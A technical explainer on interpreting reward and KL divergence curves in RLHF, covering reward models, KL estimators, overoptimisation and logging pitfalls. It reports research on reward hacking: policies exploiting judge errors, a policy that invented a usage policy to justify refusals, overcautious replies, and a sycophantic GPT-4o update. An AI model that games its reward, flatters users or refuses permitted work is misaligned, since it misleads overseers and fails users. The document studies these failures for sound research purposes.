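# Reading Reward Curves Together with KL Divergence in RLHF

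## The training loop and the two curves

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's preferences. It suits goals that nobody can write down as a rule, such as a tactful reply or a good summary, but that people recognise when they compare two answers. The method became widely known through ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022. The standard form has three stages. First, developers take a model that only continues text and teach it by example to answer questions. They then build a scorer from human comparisons of answers. Finally, the model answers many prompts, the scorer grades the answers, and an optimiser adjusts the model to raise the grades.

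People who run this last stage watch two curves. One plots the average reward, or grade, that the model receives. The other plots the KL divergence, which measures how far the model has moved from the version at the start of the stage.

### One training step

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes a training loop with few parts. The *policy* is the model being trained, which assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. The *reference policy* is a frozen copy of the policy, usually taken at the start of training. The *judge* is whatever supplies the score.

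Suppose the task is to summarise Reddit posts. The trainer draws a post from its dataset, and the policy writes a summary one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), picking each at random according to its own probabilities. The judge takes the post and the finished summary and returns a single score. The reference policy then computes the probability it would have given to each token in that summary. If the policy's probabilities are much higher, the reference policy would rarely have written this summary, and the trainer subtracts a correspondingly large penalty from the score.

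An optimiser then changes the policy's weights to make summaries that scored higher than expected more likely and the others less likely. Algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate the expected score. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind much early RLHF, trains an additional model to predict it. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) has the policy answer the same prompt several times and compares each answer's score with the group's average. After the update, the policy generates new answers and the loop repeats, often for thousands of batches.

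### Where the score comes from

In classic RLHF, a *reward model* scores the answers. It is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for each prompt and answer, and it is trained on comparisons between answers. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model and the template for much that followed, labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a chosen and a rejected answer.

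The usual way to turn pairs into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which ties the gap between two scores to the chance that a person prefers one answer to the other:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the answers and r is the score. If one answer scores one point higher than the other, the predicted probability that it is preferred is 73%, and with a two-point difference it is 88%. Training minimises −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over all the pairs. The loss on a pair is 0.31 if the reward model scores the chosen answer one point above the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores it one point below.

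The Bradley–Terry formula contains only differences between scores for answers to the same prompt, so adding a constant to every score changes no prediction. The zero of the scale is therefore arbitrary, and an average reward of 4 can't be interpreted without knowing which reward model produced it. Scores for different prompts are also hard to compare. A sample log in Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, a documentation page for the open-source training library TRL, has a score of 3.92 for a summary of one Reddit post and 6.84 for a summary of another, but Bradley–Terry training doesn't ensure that the second summary is better.

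An AI judge needs no such fitting. It is a general language model that is given a prompt, one or more answers and instructions for judging them, and writes a verdict. Some developers use it to label pairs and then train an ordinary reward model on the labels, as Anthropic did in its Constitutional AI method. Others have it grade the policy's answers inside the loop, often against a rubric, a list of criteria for one prompt. If the prompt asks for five museum artefacts, a criterion might be that the answer names exactly five.

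Much of the appeal of AI feedback is its price. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more and an AI one less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human data are noisier but less biased than AI labels. Bias is the bigger problem in training, because random errors tend to cancel over many updates, while a consistent bias pushes every update the same way. Researchers have found, for instance, that language models favour their own answers over those of other models.

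For some tasks, a program can judge the output by running unit tests on code or checking a final answer in mathematics against the known one. This is called a *verifiable reward*. Lambert points out in *Lecture 10* of a course that accompanies the book that the rest of the loop stays the same.

### Measuring drift

KL, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares two probability distributions over the same set of outcomes. In RLHF the outcomes are the possible answers to a prompt, and the formula is

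KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) · ln[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ], with the sum running over all answers y

where π is the policy and π_ref the reference policy. In words: for each answer, take the logarithm of how many times likelier the policy makes it than the reference policy does, then average those logarithms, weighting each answer by how often the policy gives it. The natural logarithm gives a result in units called nats. KL is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

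Take a prompt with only three possible answers, A, B and C. The reference policy gives them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. After some training the policy gives them with probabilities 0.25, 0.15 and 0.6, so A and B have become half as likely and C three times as likely. Then

KL = 0.25 · ln(0.5) + 0.15 · ln(0.5) + 0.6 · ln(3) = −0.17 − 0.10 + 0.66 ≈ 0.38 nats

The terms for A and B are negative, which is normal for single answers, but the average can never fall below zero. Swapping the two distributions in the formula gives 0.33 instead of 0.38, so KL is not symmetric as a true distance would be, although practitioners often call it "KL distance". RLHF puts the policy first in the formula, which makes the penalty large when the policy often gives answers that the reference policy would almost never give. Dropping an answer that the reference policy often gave adds little to the penalty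 in itself.

A prompt has too many possible answers to sum over, so trainers estimate KL from the answers the policy samples.

### The objective, and which reward is on the plot

The score that training pushes up is the *proxy reward*, so called because it stands in for a quality that nobody can measure directly. In the usual objective the policy should make this quantity as large as possible:

average proxy reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

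The coefficient β sets the price of drift. A large β holds the policy near its starting point, and a small one gives it more room to pursue the score. The whole expression is the *penalised reward*. TRL's PPO trainer logs it along with its ingredients, under names that are easy to confuse:

- `objective/scores` is the average score from the judge, that is, the raw proxy reward.
- `objective/kl` is the average KL between the policy and the reference policy.
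- `objective/non_score_reward` is β times that KL.
- `objective/rlhf_reward` is the score minus the KL term, which makes it the penalised reward.

Hugging Face defines the KL term as a positive amount to subtract, so a plotted curve that runs below zero already includes the minus sign. Another logged metric, `policy/approxkl_avg`, measures the difference between the policy and its own previous version, so it tracks the size of recent updates, not the total drift.

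The raw and penalised rewards can move in opposite directions. Suppose the judge in the three-answer example scores A at 1, B at 2 and C at 4, and β is 1. Later in training, the policy gives A and B 1% of the time each and C 98% of the time.

| Policy | Probabilities of A, B, C | `objective/scores` | `objective/kl` | `objective/rlhf_reward` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 1.90 | 0.00 | 1.90 |
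| Midway | 0.25, 0.15, 0.60 | 2.95 | 0.38 | 2.57 |
| Late | 0.01, 0.01, 0.98 | 3.95 | 1.48 | 2.47 |

Between the midway and late policies, the raw score rises by one point and KL rises by 1.10 nats. At β = 1, the penalty therefore grows slightly more than the raw score, and the penalised reward falls. Its maximum in this example is about 2.67, at a policy that gives C roughly three times in four. With β at 0.1, the same three policies would have penalised rewards of 1.90, 2.91 and 3.80, and both curves would rise.

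In practice, β is usually small because KL adds up over all the tokens of an answer. Open Instruct, a training codebase from the Allen Institute for AI, uses 0.05. At that weight, if a run's average score climbs from 4.0 to 4.5 while KL goes from 10 to 30 nats, its penalised reward drops from 3.5 to 3.0. The run is getting worse by the objective it was given, even though the score curve alone would suggest it was going well. Hugging Face advises that the penalised reward, logged as `objective/rlhf_reward`, should keep rising if training works as intended.

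A plot labelled "reward" could therefore show the reward with or without the KL penalty, and the conventions vary even within TRL. In Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, `reward` is the weighted sum of the scoring functions without the KL penalty, because GRPO puts the penalty in the loss instead. That trainer also sets β to zero by default and logs KL only when β is nonzero, so a default run has no KL curve. Weights & Biases' *Transformer Reinforcement Learning*, an early showcase of the library, calls the penalised reward "return". The trainer it uses also adjusts β during the run to steer KL towards a target, so the penalised reward can fall because β rose, even when the answers and their scores are unchanged.

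Even the raw score may include more than the reward model's output. TRL's PPO trainer has a recommended option that subtracts a fixed amount from the score of any answer that doesn't finish with an end-of-sequence token. With this option on, some of the early rise in `objective/scores` can come from the policy learning to finish its answers.

### What the score stands for

Neither the raw nor the penalised reward measures quality. To study the gap between reward and quality, researchers use a *gold reward*, a more trusted score that plays no part in training and stands in for true quality. Outside experiments, the nearest equivalent is a *held-out judge*, which grades the policy's answers without influencing its updates. Hugging Face tested its PPO trainer on a one-billion-parameter model that summarises Reddit posts, with GPT-4o mini as the held-out judge. GPT-4o mini preferred the trained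 model's summaries 64.7% of the time, compared with 33.0% for the starting model's.

*Overoptimisation* is training past the point where a higher proxy reward goes with lower true quality. Unlike an overfitted model, which does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task by the same measure, an overoptimised policy also earns high proxy rewards on new prompts, but higher rewards no longer mean better answers. *Reward hacking*, or exploiting the judge, means raising the proxy reward through the judge's errors. Lambert gives the example of a policy that repeats rare tokens because a quirk in the reward model's training led it to score them highly. A less obvious case is a policy that earns more reward by writing long, confident answers that are no more helpful than short ones. Hacking and overoptimisation often occur together, but not always. A policy can pick up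 a habit that the judge overrates while its answers are still improving overall.

The three-answer example shows that gold reward can rise or fall without changing the logs. Suppose a gold reward matches the judge's scores for A and B but gives C a 0, because C is fluent but contains a false claim. Average gold reward then falls from 1.10 at the start to 0.55 midway and 0.03 late in training. If the gold reward matches the judge's score for C as well, the average rises from 1.90 to 3.95. Every number in the table is the same in both cases. That includes KL, which depends on how much the probabilities have changed, not on whether the newly favoured answer is good.

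Lambert shows both curves from a real run in which GRPO trained OLMo 2 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, with a verifiable reward and β set to zero. Over about a million episodes, the reward climbs while KL rises and then fluctuates. He calls this shape healthy, and there is good reason to believe him because a program checked the answers. If the same curves came from a run against a learned reward model, a reader would have to ask what the rising score consisted of, and whether the KL curve could help answer that, either by levelling off while training continued (a *saturating KL*) or by continuing to grow.

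## Why a rising average reward is not evidence enough

### What a score difference predicts

The height of a reward curve means little because the zero of the scale is arbitrary, but a rise in the curve predicts how often people will prefer the trained policy's answers to the starting model's. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a policy whose answers have all gained one point should beat its starting model in 73% of comparisons. This holds only if the reward model is *calibrated*, meaning that people choose the higher-scored answer as often as the formula predicts from the score gap.

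*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) checked this for Anthropic's early assistants. For pairs of answers that the reward model had not seen, the paper compared the score gap with how often crowdworkers had chosen the higher-scored answer. Reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons followed the formula closely. Those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons were slightly under-confident, meaning that people chose the higher-scored answer a little more often than the gap implied.

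That result covers only the range of scores in the test. When Bai and colleagues kept only pairs in which both answers scored above a threshold, the reward model's accuracy dropped as they raised the threshold. Good answers are harder to tell apart, and the dataset held few excellent ones to learn from. Training moves the policy toward these high-scoring answers, where the reward model is least accurate. A later reward model from the same group picked the preferred answer in 74% of pairs from their initial model but in only 67% of pairs from policies that had already gone through RLHF.

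When crowdworkers compared snapshots of a policy from different points in a run, the policy had improved, but by much less than its scores predicted. Much of the shortfall arose because the training scores were for single replies to existing conversations, while the crowdworkers talked with the models from the start. Another possible cause is that score gaps don't add up reliably. If A scores two points above B, and B two points above C, the formula that converts score gaps into preference rates predicts that people prefer A to C 98% of the time. That prediction can be wrong even if both two-point gaps are accurate.

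Calibration also varies with the task. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models from a public benchmark and found that better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate. This link was weakest for mathematics and for instructions with precise constraints, where one small slip can make an answer worthless. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) found that one reward model's scores for correct and incorrect answers to school mathematics problems overlapped heavily. A developer can refit the scores to observed win rates, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that the correction goes out of date during training, as the policy's scores drift from those used for the fit.

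### Selection for the judge's errors

Even if a reward model's errors average out to zero, its scores will overstate the progress of a policy trained on them. An answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overestimates its quality, and training favours it in both cases.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the simplest case. Let X be the true quality of an answer and Z the judge's error, so that the score is X + Z. Assume that both follow normal distributions and that the error is independent of quality. Then, for answers that score a given amount above average,

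expected true gain = proxy gain × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

The fraction is the share of the variance in scores that comes from quality. If quality and error have equal variance, it is one half. If the error has twice the standard deviation of quality, its variance is four times as large and the fraction is one fifth.

Suppose a judge's score for an answer is its true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If a developer samples 16 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, that answer will on average score 2.50 points above the mean, of which 1.25 points are true quality and 1.25 are error. Sampling more answers gives the developer more chances to pick an overrated one, and it doesn't average the error away, because the judge gives the same answer the same score each time.

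This effect is known as *regressional Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It shrinks gains without reversing them. If the developer picks from 100 answers instead of 16, the winner's score rises to 3.55 above the mean and its quality to 1.77. The fraction in the formula is always positive, so a higher proxy reward goes with higher expected quality however noisy the judge is. If quality falls while the proxy reward rises, regressional Goodhart cannot be the only cause.

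### Why quality can fall

Gao and colleagues saw gold reward rise and then fall as the proxy reward climbed. They attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the reward model may learn that longer is better at any length. This does no harm until the policy writes answers longer than any in the data.

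Another possible cause is the shape of the error distribution. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when errors are heavy-tailed, with extreme values much more common than in a normal distribution, a policy can get an arbitrarily high proxy reward at almost no KL while its answers are no better than the starting model's. It does this by occasionally producing a hugely overrated answer. But if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, lowering β raises true quality without limit.

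Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed, although they could not search every possible answer. They therefore suspect that the fall Gao and colleagues saw has to do with dependence between error and quality, where the features that earn undeserved points also make answers worse. An answer that repeats *Javascript* fifty times, for example, is both overrated and bad. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) describes the extreme case, in which the largest errors occur among the worst answers and strong enough optimisation makes quality fall without limit.

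How strong must the dependence be? For normal distributions, the fraction in the formula becomes

(Var(X) + Cov(X, Z)) / Var(X + Z)

where Cov(X, Z), the covariance, is negative when the judge tends to overrate bad answers. For quality to fall, it has to be below −Var(X). A covariance can't be larger in size than the product of the two standard deviations, so this is possible only if the error varies more than quality does. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (2025) proves the matching result: as long as the true goal varies more than the error, pushing up the proxy also pushes up the goal. A judge can satisfy that condition on ordinary answers and violate it on the unusual ones that training finds.

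Which answers the judge gets wrong also matters. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) analyse a policy that maximises the penalised reward exactly, with quality and scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the reference policy. Their formulas give the values below for an accurate judge and for one that ranks the worse half of the answers correctly but the better half in reverse.

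| β | KL (nats) | Average proxy reward | Average quality, accurate judge | Average quality, better half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| 0.10 | 1.30 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 0.05 | 2.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.55 |

With the faulty judge, quality rises at first because the policy stops giving the worst answers. It then falls as the policy concentrates on answers that the judge wrongly ranks highest. KL and proxy reward are identical for both judges in every row. Reversing the ranking of the worse half instead would hardly matter. At β = 0.10, quality would still be about 0.90, since by then fewer than 1% of the policy's answers come from that half. A reward model can have good overall accuracy and still be a poor training signal if its mistakes are among the answers it scores highest.

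### The split experiment

In 2022, Bai and colleagues looked for this kind of failure by adapting the standard machine learning practice of holding back part of the data for testing. They split their human comparisons into two halves and trained a separate reward model on each. One model supplied the reward during training, while the other was used only to test the policy by scoring its answers along the way. Before comparing the scores, they subtracted each model's average score on a common set of answers, because the zero point of each scale is arbitrary.

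The two scores agreed closely early in training. With the largest models, of 52 billion parameters, they began to diverge after about 150,000 training samples, and from then on the reward model used to train the policy gave the higher average. Both reward models had been trained on the same kind of data, so the extra points must have come at least partly from quirks of the one used to train the policy. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones. The answers were at most 32 tokens long, so the 150,000 figure can't be used to predict when a modern run will go wrong.

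Later experiments have found the same separation with AI judges. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model on medical questions, with GPT-4o mini grading the answers against rubrics. A panel of three stronger models graded the same answers by the same rubrics. GPT-4o mini's reward climbed steeply, while the panel's rose much less and levelled off. Early in training, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the rubric points that GPT-4o mini had newly credited; by the end, it rejected 65%. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gains by step 450, but the training reward showed no sign of the peak. When a stronger model graded the answers during training, its reward stayed close to the panel's and the HealthBench score kept improving.

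A judge's accuracy on a fixed test set is a poor guide to how well it will work when a policy is trained against it. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained AI judges of fiction, some that reasoned before giving a verdict and some that answered at once. The reasoning judges agreed more often with a larger gold judge on human-written stories. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policies trained on the quick judges reached higher peak ratings from the gold judge. In one run with a reasoning judge, the policy's gold rating peaked at 803 and had fallen to 501 by step 460.

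Agreement between two reward models is weaker evidence that training is going well than a gap between their scores is that something is wrong. Bai and colleagues warned that their two models might share errors, because the same pool of crowdworkers had labelled both halves of the data. Those crowdworkers often preferred answers with web links that didn't work. Two models trained on such labels could both reward fake links, and their scores would never diverge.

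*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-billion-parameter policy that earned very high scores from both its training judge and the much larger gold judge. The policy refused requests, invented a usage policy that forbade them, and added an assessment that the refusal was appropriate. With the same strategy, it also won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash when judged by GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training.

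Testing a policy on new prompts is no substitute for scoring it with a new judge, because an overoptimised policy scores well on new prompts too. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) uses rewards on held-out prompts as its main check that gains aren't confined to the training prompts. When the same judge scores both sets, such rewards can show only that the gains extend to new prompts.

### What an average can hide

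An average also doesn't show which prompts the gains came from. Bai and colleagues noticed this when some of their policies began to give the same exaggerated reply to any remotely sensitive question, for instance recommending therapy to users who expressed the slightest displeasure. They plotted the scores for helpfulness and harmlessness prompts separately. The policy's harmlessness scores had reached the upper tail of the comparison data, where the reward model had few examples to learn from, while its helpfulness scores were still well within the usual range and probably had room to improve. A single curve would have shown the reward rising, but not that the policy was overoptimised for harmlessness and undertrained for helpfulness.

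The data was partly to blame. A flat refusal is easy to learn and scores well on harmful requests. Crowdworkers had also been picking the *more* harmful of two answers, which taught the reward model what to avoid but little about what an excellent reply looks like. Bai and colleagues partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

Something similar can happen when the reward combines several signals. In *Lecture 9*, Lambert recounts how OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward for a GPT-4o update in April 2025. The training run's metrics looked healthy, but the ratings outweighed the other signals, and the model began to validate almost anything users told it. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after release.

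Large gains on a few prompts can outweigh losses on most of them. If the answers to ten prompts each gain one point, the average rises by one point and the new policy should win 73% of comparisons with the old one. If one answer instead gains 19 points and the other nine lose one point each, the average still rises by one point, but the predicted win rate is 34%, because the new policy is almost certain to win on one prompt and has only a 27% chance on each of the rest. A single prompt can raise the average score by any amount, but its effect on the win rate is limited because every prompt counts equally.

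### The same reward at different KL

Suppose two PPO runs start from the same model and use the same judge. Both end two points above their starting score, one at a KL of 10 nats and the other at 60. If answers are 200 tokens long, the 10-nat policy typically makes each token it writes about 5% more likely than the reference policy does, and the 60-nat policy makes each about 35% more likely.

If the reward model was trained on answers from the starting model or a similar one, the 10-nat policy still writes answers fairly similar to that data. Its two-point gain is therefore more likely to match the preference probability given by the Bradley–Terry formula. The 60-nat policy has moved much further from that data and earns no more reward. Its answers aren't necessarily worse, because, as Gao and colleagues note, a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases KL without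 affecting quality. But the reward model's score is weaker evidence for this policy, so a developer who can afford only one human evaluation should use it on the 60-nat run.

The comparison is fair only between runs with similar training methods. Picking the best of several samples uses far less KL than reinforcement learning for a similar gain. A KL penalty can also make the comparison misleading. Gao and colleagues found that penalised runs got more proxy reward than unpenalised runs at the same KL, but no more gold reward. If the 10-nat run has a low KL because of a penalty, part of its apparent efficiency may be proxy reward with no matching gain in gold reward. And if gold reward was still rising with KL at that stage, the 60-nat run could even be better.

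## How KL is measured and what distorts the curve

Comparing a run at a KL of 10 nats with one at 60 makes sense only if both figures are accurate and measure the same thing. Both are estimates from sampled answers, and trainers compute them in several ways.

### Three estimators

Three formulas estimate KL from π and π_ref, here the probabilities that the policy and the reference policy give to each sampled token. Trainers know them by the labels that Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, gave them:

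- k1 = ln(π / π_ref)
- k2 = ½ · [ln(π / π_ref)]²
- k3 = π_ref / π − 1 + ln(π / π_ref)

The k1 estimator is the logarithm from the definition of KL, so its average over many samples is the KL. k3 adds a term that averages zero over the policy's samples, which leaves the average unchanged and usually cancels much of the noise. k2 has a slightly different average, which is close to the KL when the two models are similar.

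Suppose the policy gives tokens A and B a probability of 0.5 each, while the reference policy gives them 0.25 and 0.75. The true KL is 0.144 nats.

| Estimator | Value if A is sampled | Value if B is sampled | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.693 | −0.405 | 0.144 | 0.549 |
| k2 | 0.240 | 0.082 | 0.161 | 0.079 |
| k3 | 0.193 | 0.095 | 0.144 | 0.049 |

Only k1 can be negative on a single sample, and it is by far the noisiest here. An average of four k1 samples falls below zero 31% of the time. Early in a run, when the true KL is tiny, a brief dip below zero in a k1 curve is usually noise.

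Schulman measured the noise in the three estimators using pairs of normal distributions. At a true KL of 0.005, the standard deviation of k1 was 20 times the KL, compared with 1.4 times for k2 and k3. To reduce the standard error to 10% of the KL, a trainer would need about 40,000 samples with k1 but about 200 with k3. At a true KL of 0.5, the three were about equally noisy, and k2 was 25% too high on average.

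Schulman concluded that k3 appears strictly better than the others. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, object that this holds only while the policy and the reference are similar, and that k3's variance can be infinite when they are not. For example, if a policy gives A 99.9% of the time and B 0.1%, while the reference gives each half the time, the true KL is 0.69, but k3 is 0.19 on A and 493 on B. About nine in ten batches of 100 tokens contain no B, and k3 averages 0.19 in those. With one B, the average jumps to about 5. k1 would average 0.69 without a B and 0.62 with one. A k3 curve that is mostly low with occasional tall spikes may come from a policy that has almost stopped using tokens the reference often used.

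A trainer could remove some of this noise by summing over the whole vocabulary at each position instead of using only the sampled token. That takes a lot of memory, because the trainer would have to store a value for every token in the vocabulary, at every position, for both models. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, report that modern vocabularies have 130,000 to 260,000 tokens. They instead compute the sum exactly for the most likely tokens and estimate the rest from a sample.

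### Sum or mean

The KL of a whole answer is the expected sum of the KLs at its tokens. If the policy drifts by 0.05 nats per token, a 200-token answer has a KL of 10 nats and a 400-token answer has 20. KL can therefore double because answers get longer, even when the drift per token stays the same.

Some libraries log KL summed over each answer's tokens, and others log the mean per token. According to Hugging Face, TRL's PPO trainer sums KL over the tokens before it applies β. GRPO's formula divides each answer's KL by its length, and Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes the GRPO trainer's `kl` metric as an average. If answers grow from 200 to 400 tokens at a constant 0.05 nats per token, a summed curve doubles while a per-token curve stays flat. If KL per token instead falls to 0.03 nats as the answers double in length, the per-token curve falls while the sum rises from 10 to 12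 nats.

The reported per-token KL also depends on how the mean is taken. Suppose a batch holds a 100-token answer with a mean KL of 0.10 nats per token and a 900-token answer with 0.02. Averaging the two answers' means gives 0.06, but averaging over all 1,000 tokens gives 0.028, because the long answer counts nine times as much as the short one.

Rules of thumb for summed KL depend on answer length. Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* advises keeping KL between 0 and 10, and its sample settings cap answers at 32 tokens. Ten nats over 32 tokens is 0.31 nats per token, so the policy typically makes each token it writes about 37% likelier than the reference policy does. Over 2,000 tokens, the same total would mean each token is typically only about 0.5% likelier. When summed KL rises, the simplest check is to divide it by the average answer length, although a change in length can also be a sign of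 drift.

### How the average turns negative

True KL is never negative. If the average KL estimate stays below zero over many batches, the sampled tokens don't follow the probabilities in the formula. All three estimators require tokens sampled from the policy's own distribution, and common generation settings violate that requirement.

*Top-k sampling*, which picks only from the k most likely tokens, can make the KL estimate negative. Suppose the reference policy gives three tokens probabilities of 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05, and training has flattened the policy to 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The true KL is 0.24 nats. With k set to 2, the sampler never picks the third token, which is the only one whose probability rose. Of the two tokens it can pick, one has become less likely and the other hasn't changed, so k1 averages −0.22 nats per token. Over a 50-token answer, that adds up to −10.8 nats.

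A negative KL estimate turns the penalty into a bonus. At β = 0.05, the policy in this example receives 0.54 points per answer for flattening its distribution. Hugging Face warns that exploiting this bug may be much easier for a policy than learning what the judge rewards. The bonus has no upper limit, since a logarithm can be arbitrarily negative.

A minimum answer length opens a larger loophole. The sampler ignores the end-of-sequence token until the answer is long enough, so the policy can put most of its probability on that token without stopping early. If it gives the token 90%, every token the sampler writes has about a tenth of its former probability and contributes −2.3 nats to the measured KL. Over a minimum length of 20 tokens, the total is −46 nats, which gives a bonus of 2.3 points. Hugging Face's FAQ now has the high and low probabilities the wrong way round, but *Negative KL-divergence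 RLHF implementation*, a forum thread, quotes an older version that has them right. The older version also lists padding, the filler tokens that make all answers in a batch the same length. Unless the trainer masks them, the policy can lower the measured KL by giving them very low probabilities.

Switching to k3 hides the fault because its average in the top-k example, 0.05, is positive and plausible but only a fifth of the true value. PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* cautions that when the tokens come from a distribution other than the one the estimator assumes, the result stays non-negative but no longer estimates KL in either direction. k1 is more useful for finding sampling bugs because it can go negative.

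Hugging Face's remedy is to sample from the full distribution, with no top-k, no minimum length and no *top-p* (a cut-off that keeps only the most likely tokens up to a given total probability). DeepSeek-AI prefers to keep such cut-offs because they stop the policy from training on extremely unlikely tokens. Its trainer records which tokens the sampler excluded and excludes the same ones when it computes the policy's probabilities (*DeepSeek-V3.2*, 2025). The probabilities in the KL formula must also be computed at the sampling temperature. TRL's PPO trainer samples at 0.7 by default, which favours likely tokens.

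### When the logged KL is not the penalised KL

Even a correct estimate of KL can produce a faulty penalty. A trainer can subtract β times the estimate from the score, as a plain number, and let the optimiser treat the result like any other reward. It can instead add the estimate to the loss, which the optimiser minimises, and differentiate it. PPO usually puts k1 in the reward, and GRPO puts k3 in the loss.

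Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, showed that differentiating an estimate of KL generally doesn't give the gradient needed to reduce KL. KL depends on both the log ratio of each answer and how often the policy gives that answer. Differentiating the estimate on a fixed batch accounts only for the change in the log ratio. For k1, this gradient averages exactly zero, because the probabilities of all answers must sum to one, so any increase in one is offset by decreases in others.

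In the example with tokens A and B, the policy has made A too likely relative to the reference policy. Suppose the optimiser can adjust only the log-odds of A. The correct gradient of KL is then 0.275, a pull back towards the reference policy. The estimators give these average pulls:

| Estimator | In the reward | In the loss |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.275 | 0 |
| k2 | 0.040 | 0.275 |
| k3 | 0.025 | 0.250 |

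Of the six combinations, only k1 in the reward and k2 in the loss are right. Liu and colleagues proved that these two have the same gradient as long as the current policy generated the samples. So k2 is the right estimator to differentiate, even though it is the only one whose value is biased.

k3 in the loss comes close here because it follows the gradient of KL with the two models swapped, and the two versions are similar when drift is small. They separate as drift grows. For a token that has become 100 times likelier than under the reference policy, the correct gradient has a weight of 4.6 and k3's has 0.99. For one that has become 100 times rarer, the weights are −4.6 and −99. The penalty is thus too weak on the tokens the policy has come to overuse and violent on those it has nearly dropped.

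k3 in the reward is worse. Its value is positive for any change in probability, so subtracting it from the score also punishes tokens that have become too rare, which makes them rarer still. If the policy gave A 99% of the time, the pull would be −0.68, away from the reference policy.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested k1 and k3 in both positions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 math problems with β set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1, and used a program to check the answers.

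- With k1 in the loss, training was unstable at two of the four values of β for Qwen and at three for Llama. The stable Qwen runs performed about as well as runs with no penalty, as the zero gradient predicts. When the trainer made four updates per batch instead of one, every Qwen run collapsed.
- With k3 in the reward, training partly or completely collapsed at every β.
- With k3 in the loss, training was stable.
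- With k1 in the reward, training was stable and the results were better. At β = 0.05, Qwen scored 64.0% on a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, compared with 61.3% for k3 in the loss. On college physics, chemistry and biology questions, which were not part of training, its relative advantage averaged 19%. For Llama, the advantage was 16% on mathematics and 4% on the science questions.

k1 in the loss is the most misleading case for anyone reading a log. The KL on the plot is correct, β is set to a sensible value, and no penalty is acting. A developer who sees KL climb might raise β, which only adds noise. When Tang and Munos trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics, this setup used the most KL for a given reward whatever the value of β. They listed TRL and Open Instruct among the open-source projects that might be affected by errors of this kind.

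With k3 in the loss, the size of the error depends on the drift. In the same Llama experiment, at β = 0.001, k3 in the loss and the correct gradient gave similar rewards at each level of KL, which Tang and Munos attribute to the run's low KL. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the KL between them, which was large at the start. The correct gradient steadily reduced KL, while k3 reduced it only a little.

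Sometimes the fault appears on the plot. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) compared the three estimators in the loss for diffusion language models, which fill in masked text instead of writing from left to right. With k1, the estimated KL dropped sharply below zero and the gradients exploded, while both stayed smooth with k2. An optimiser can always reduce k1 on a given batch by making the sampled answers less likely, even when k1 is already negative.

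Several recent methods log one KL estimator and differentiate another. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) proposes "k3+", which has the value of k3 and the gradient of k2. DeepSeek-V3.2's trainer multiplies k3 by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability at sampling, which corrects the gradient and also accounts for samples from a slightly older policy. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that uncorrected k3 gave very large weights to tokens that had become very unlikely under the policy, which made updates noisy and lowered the quality of later samples.

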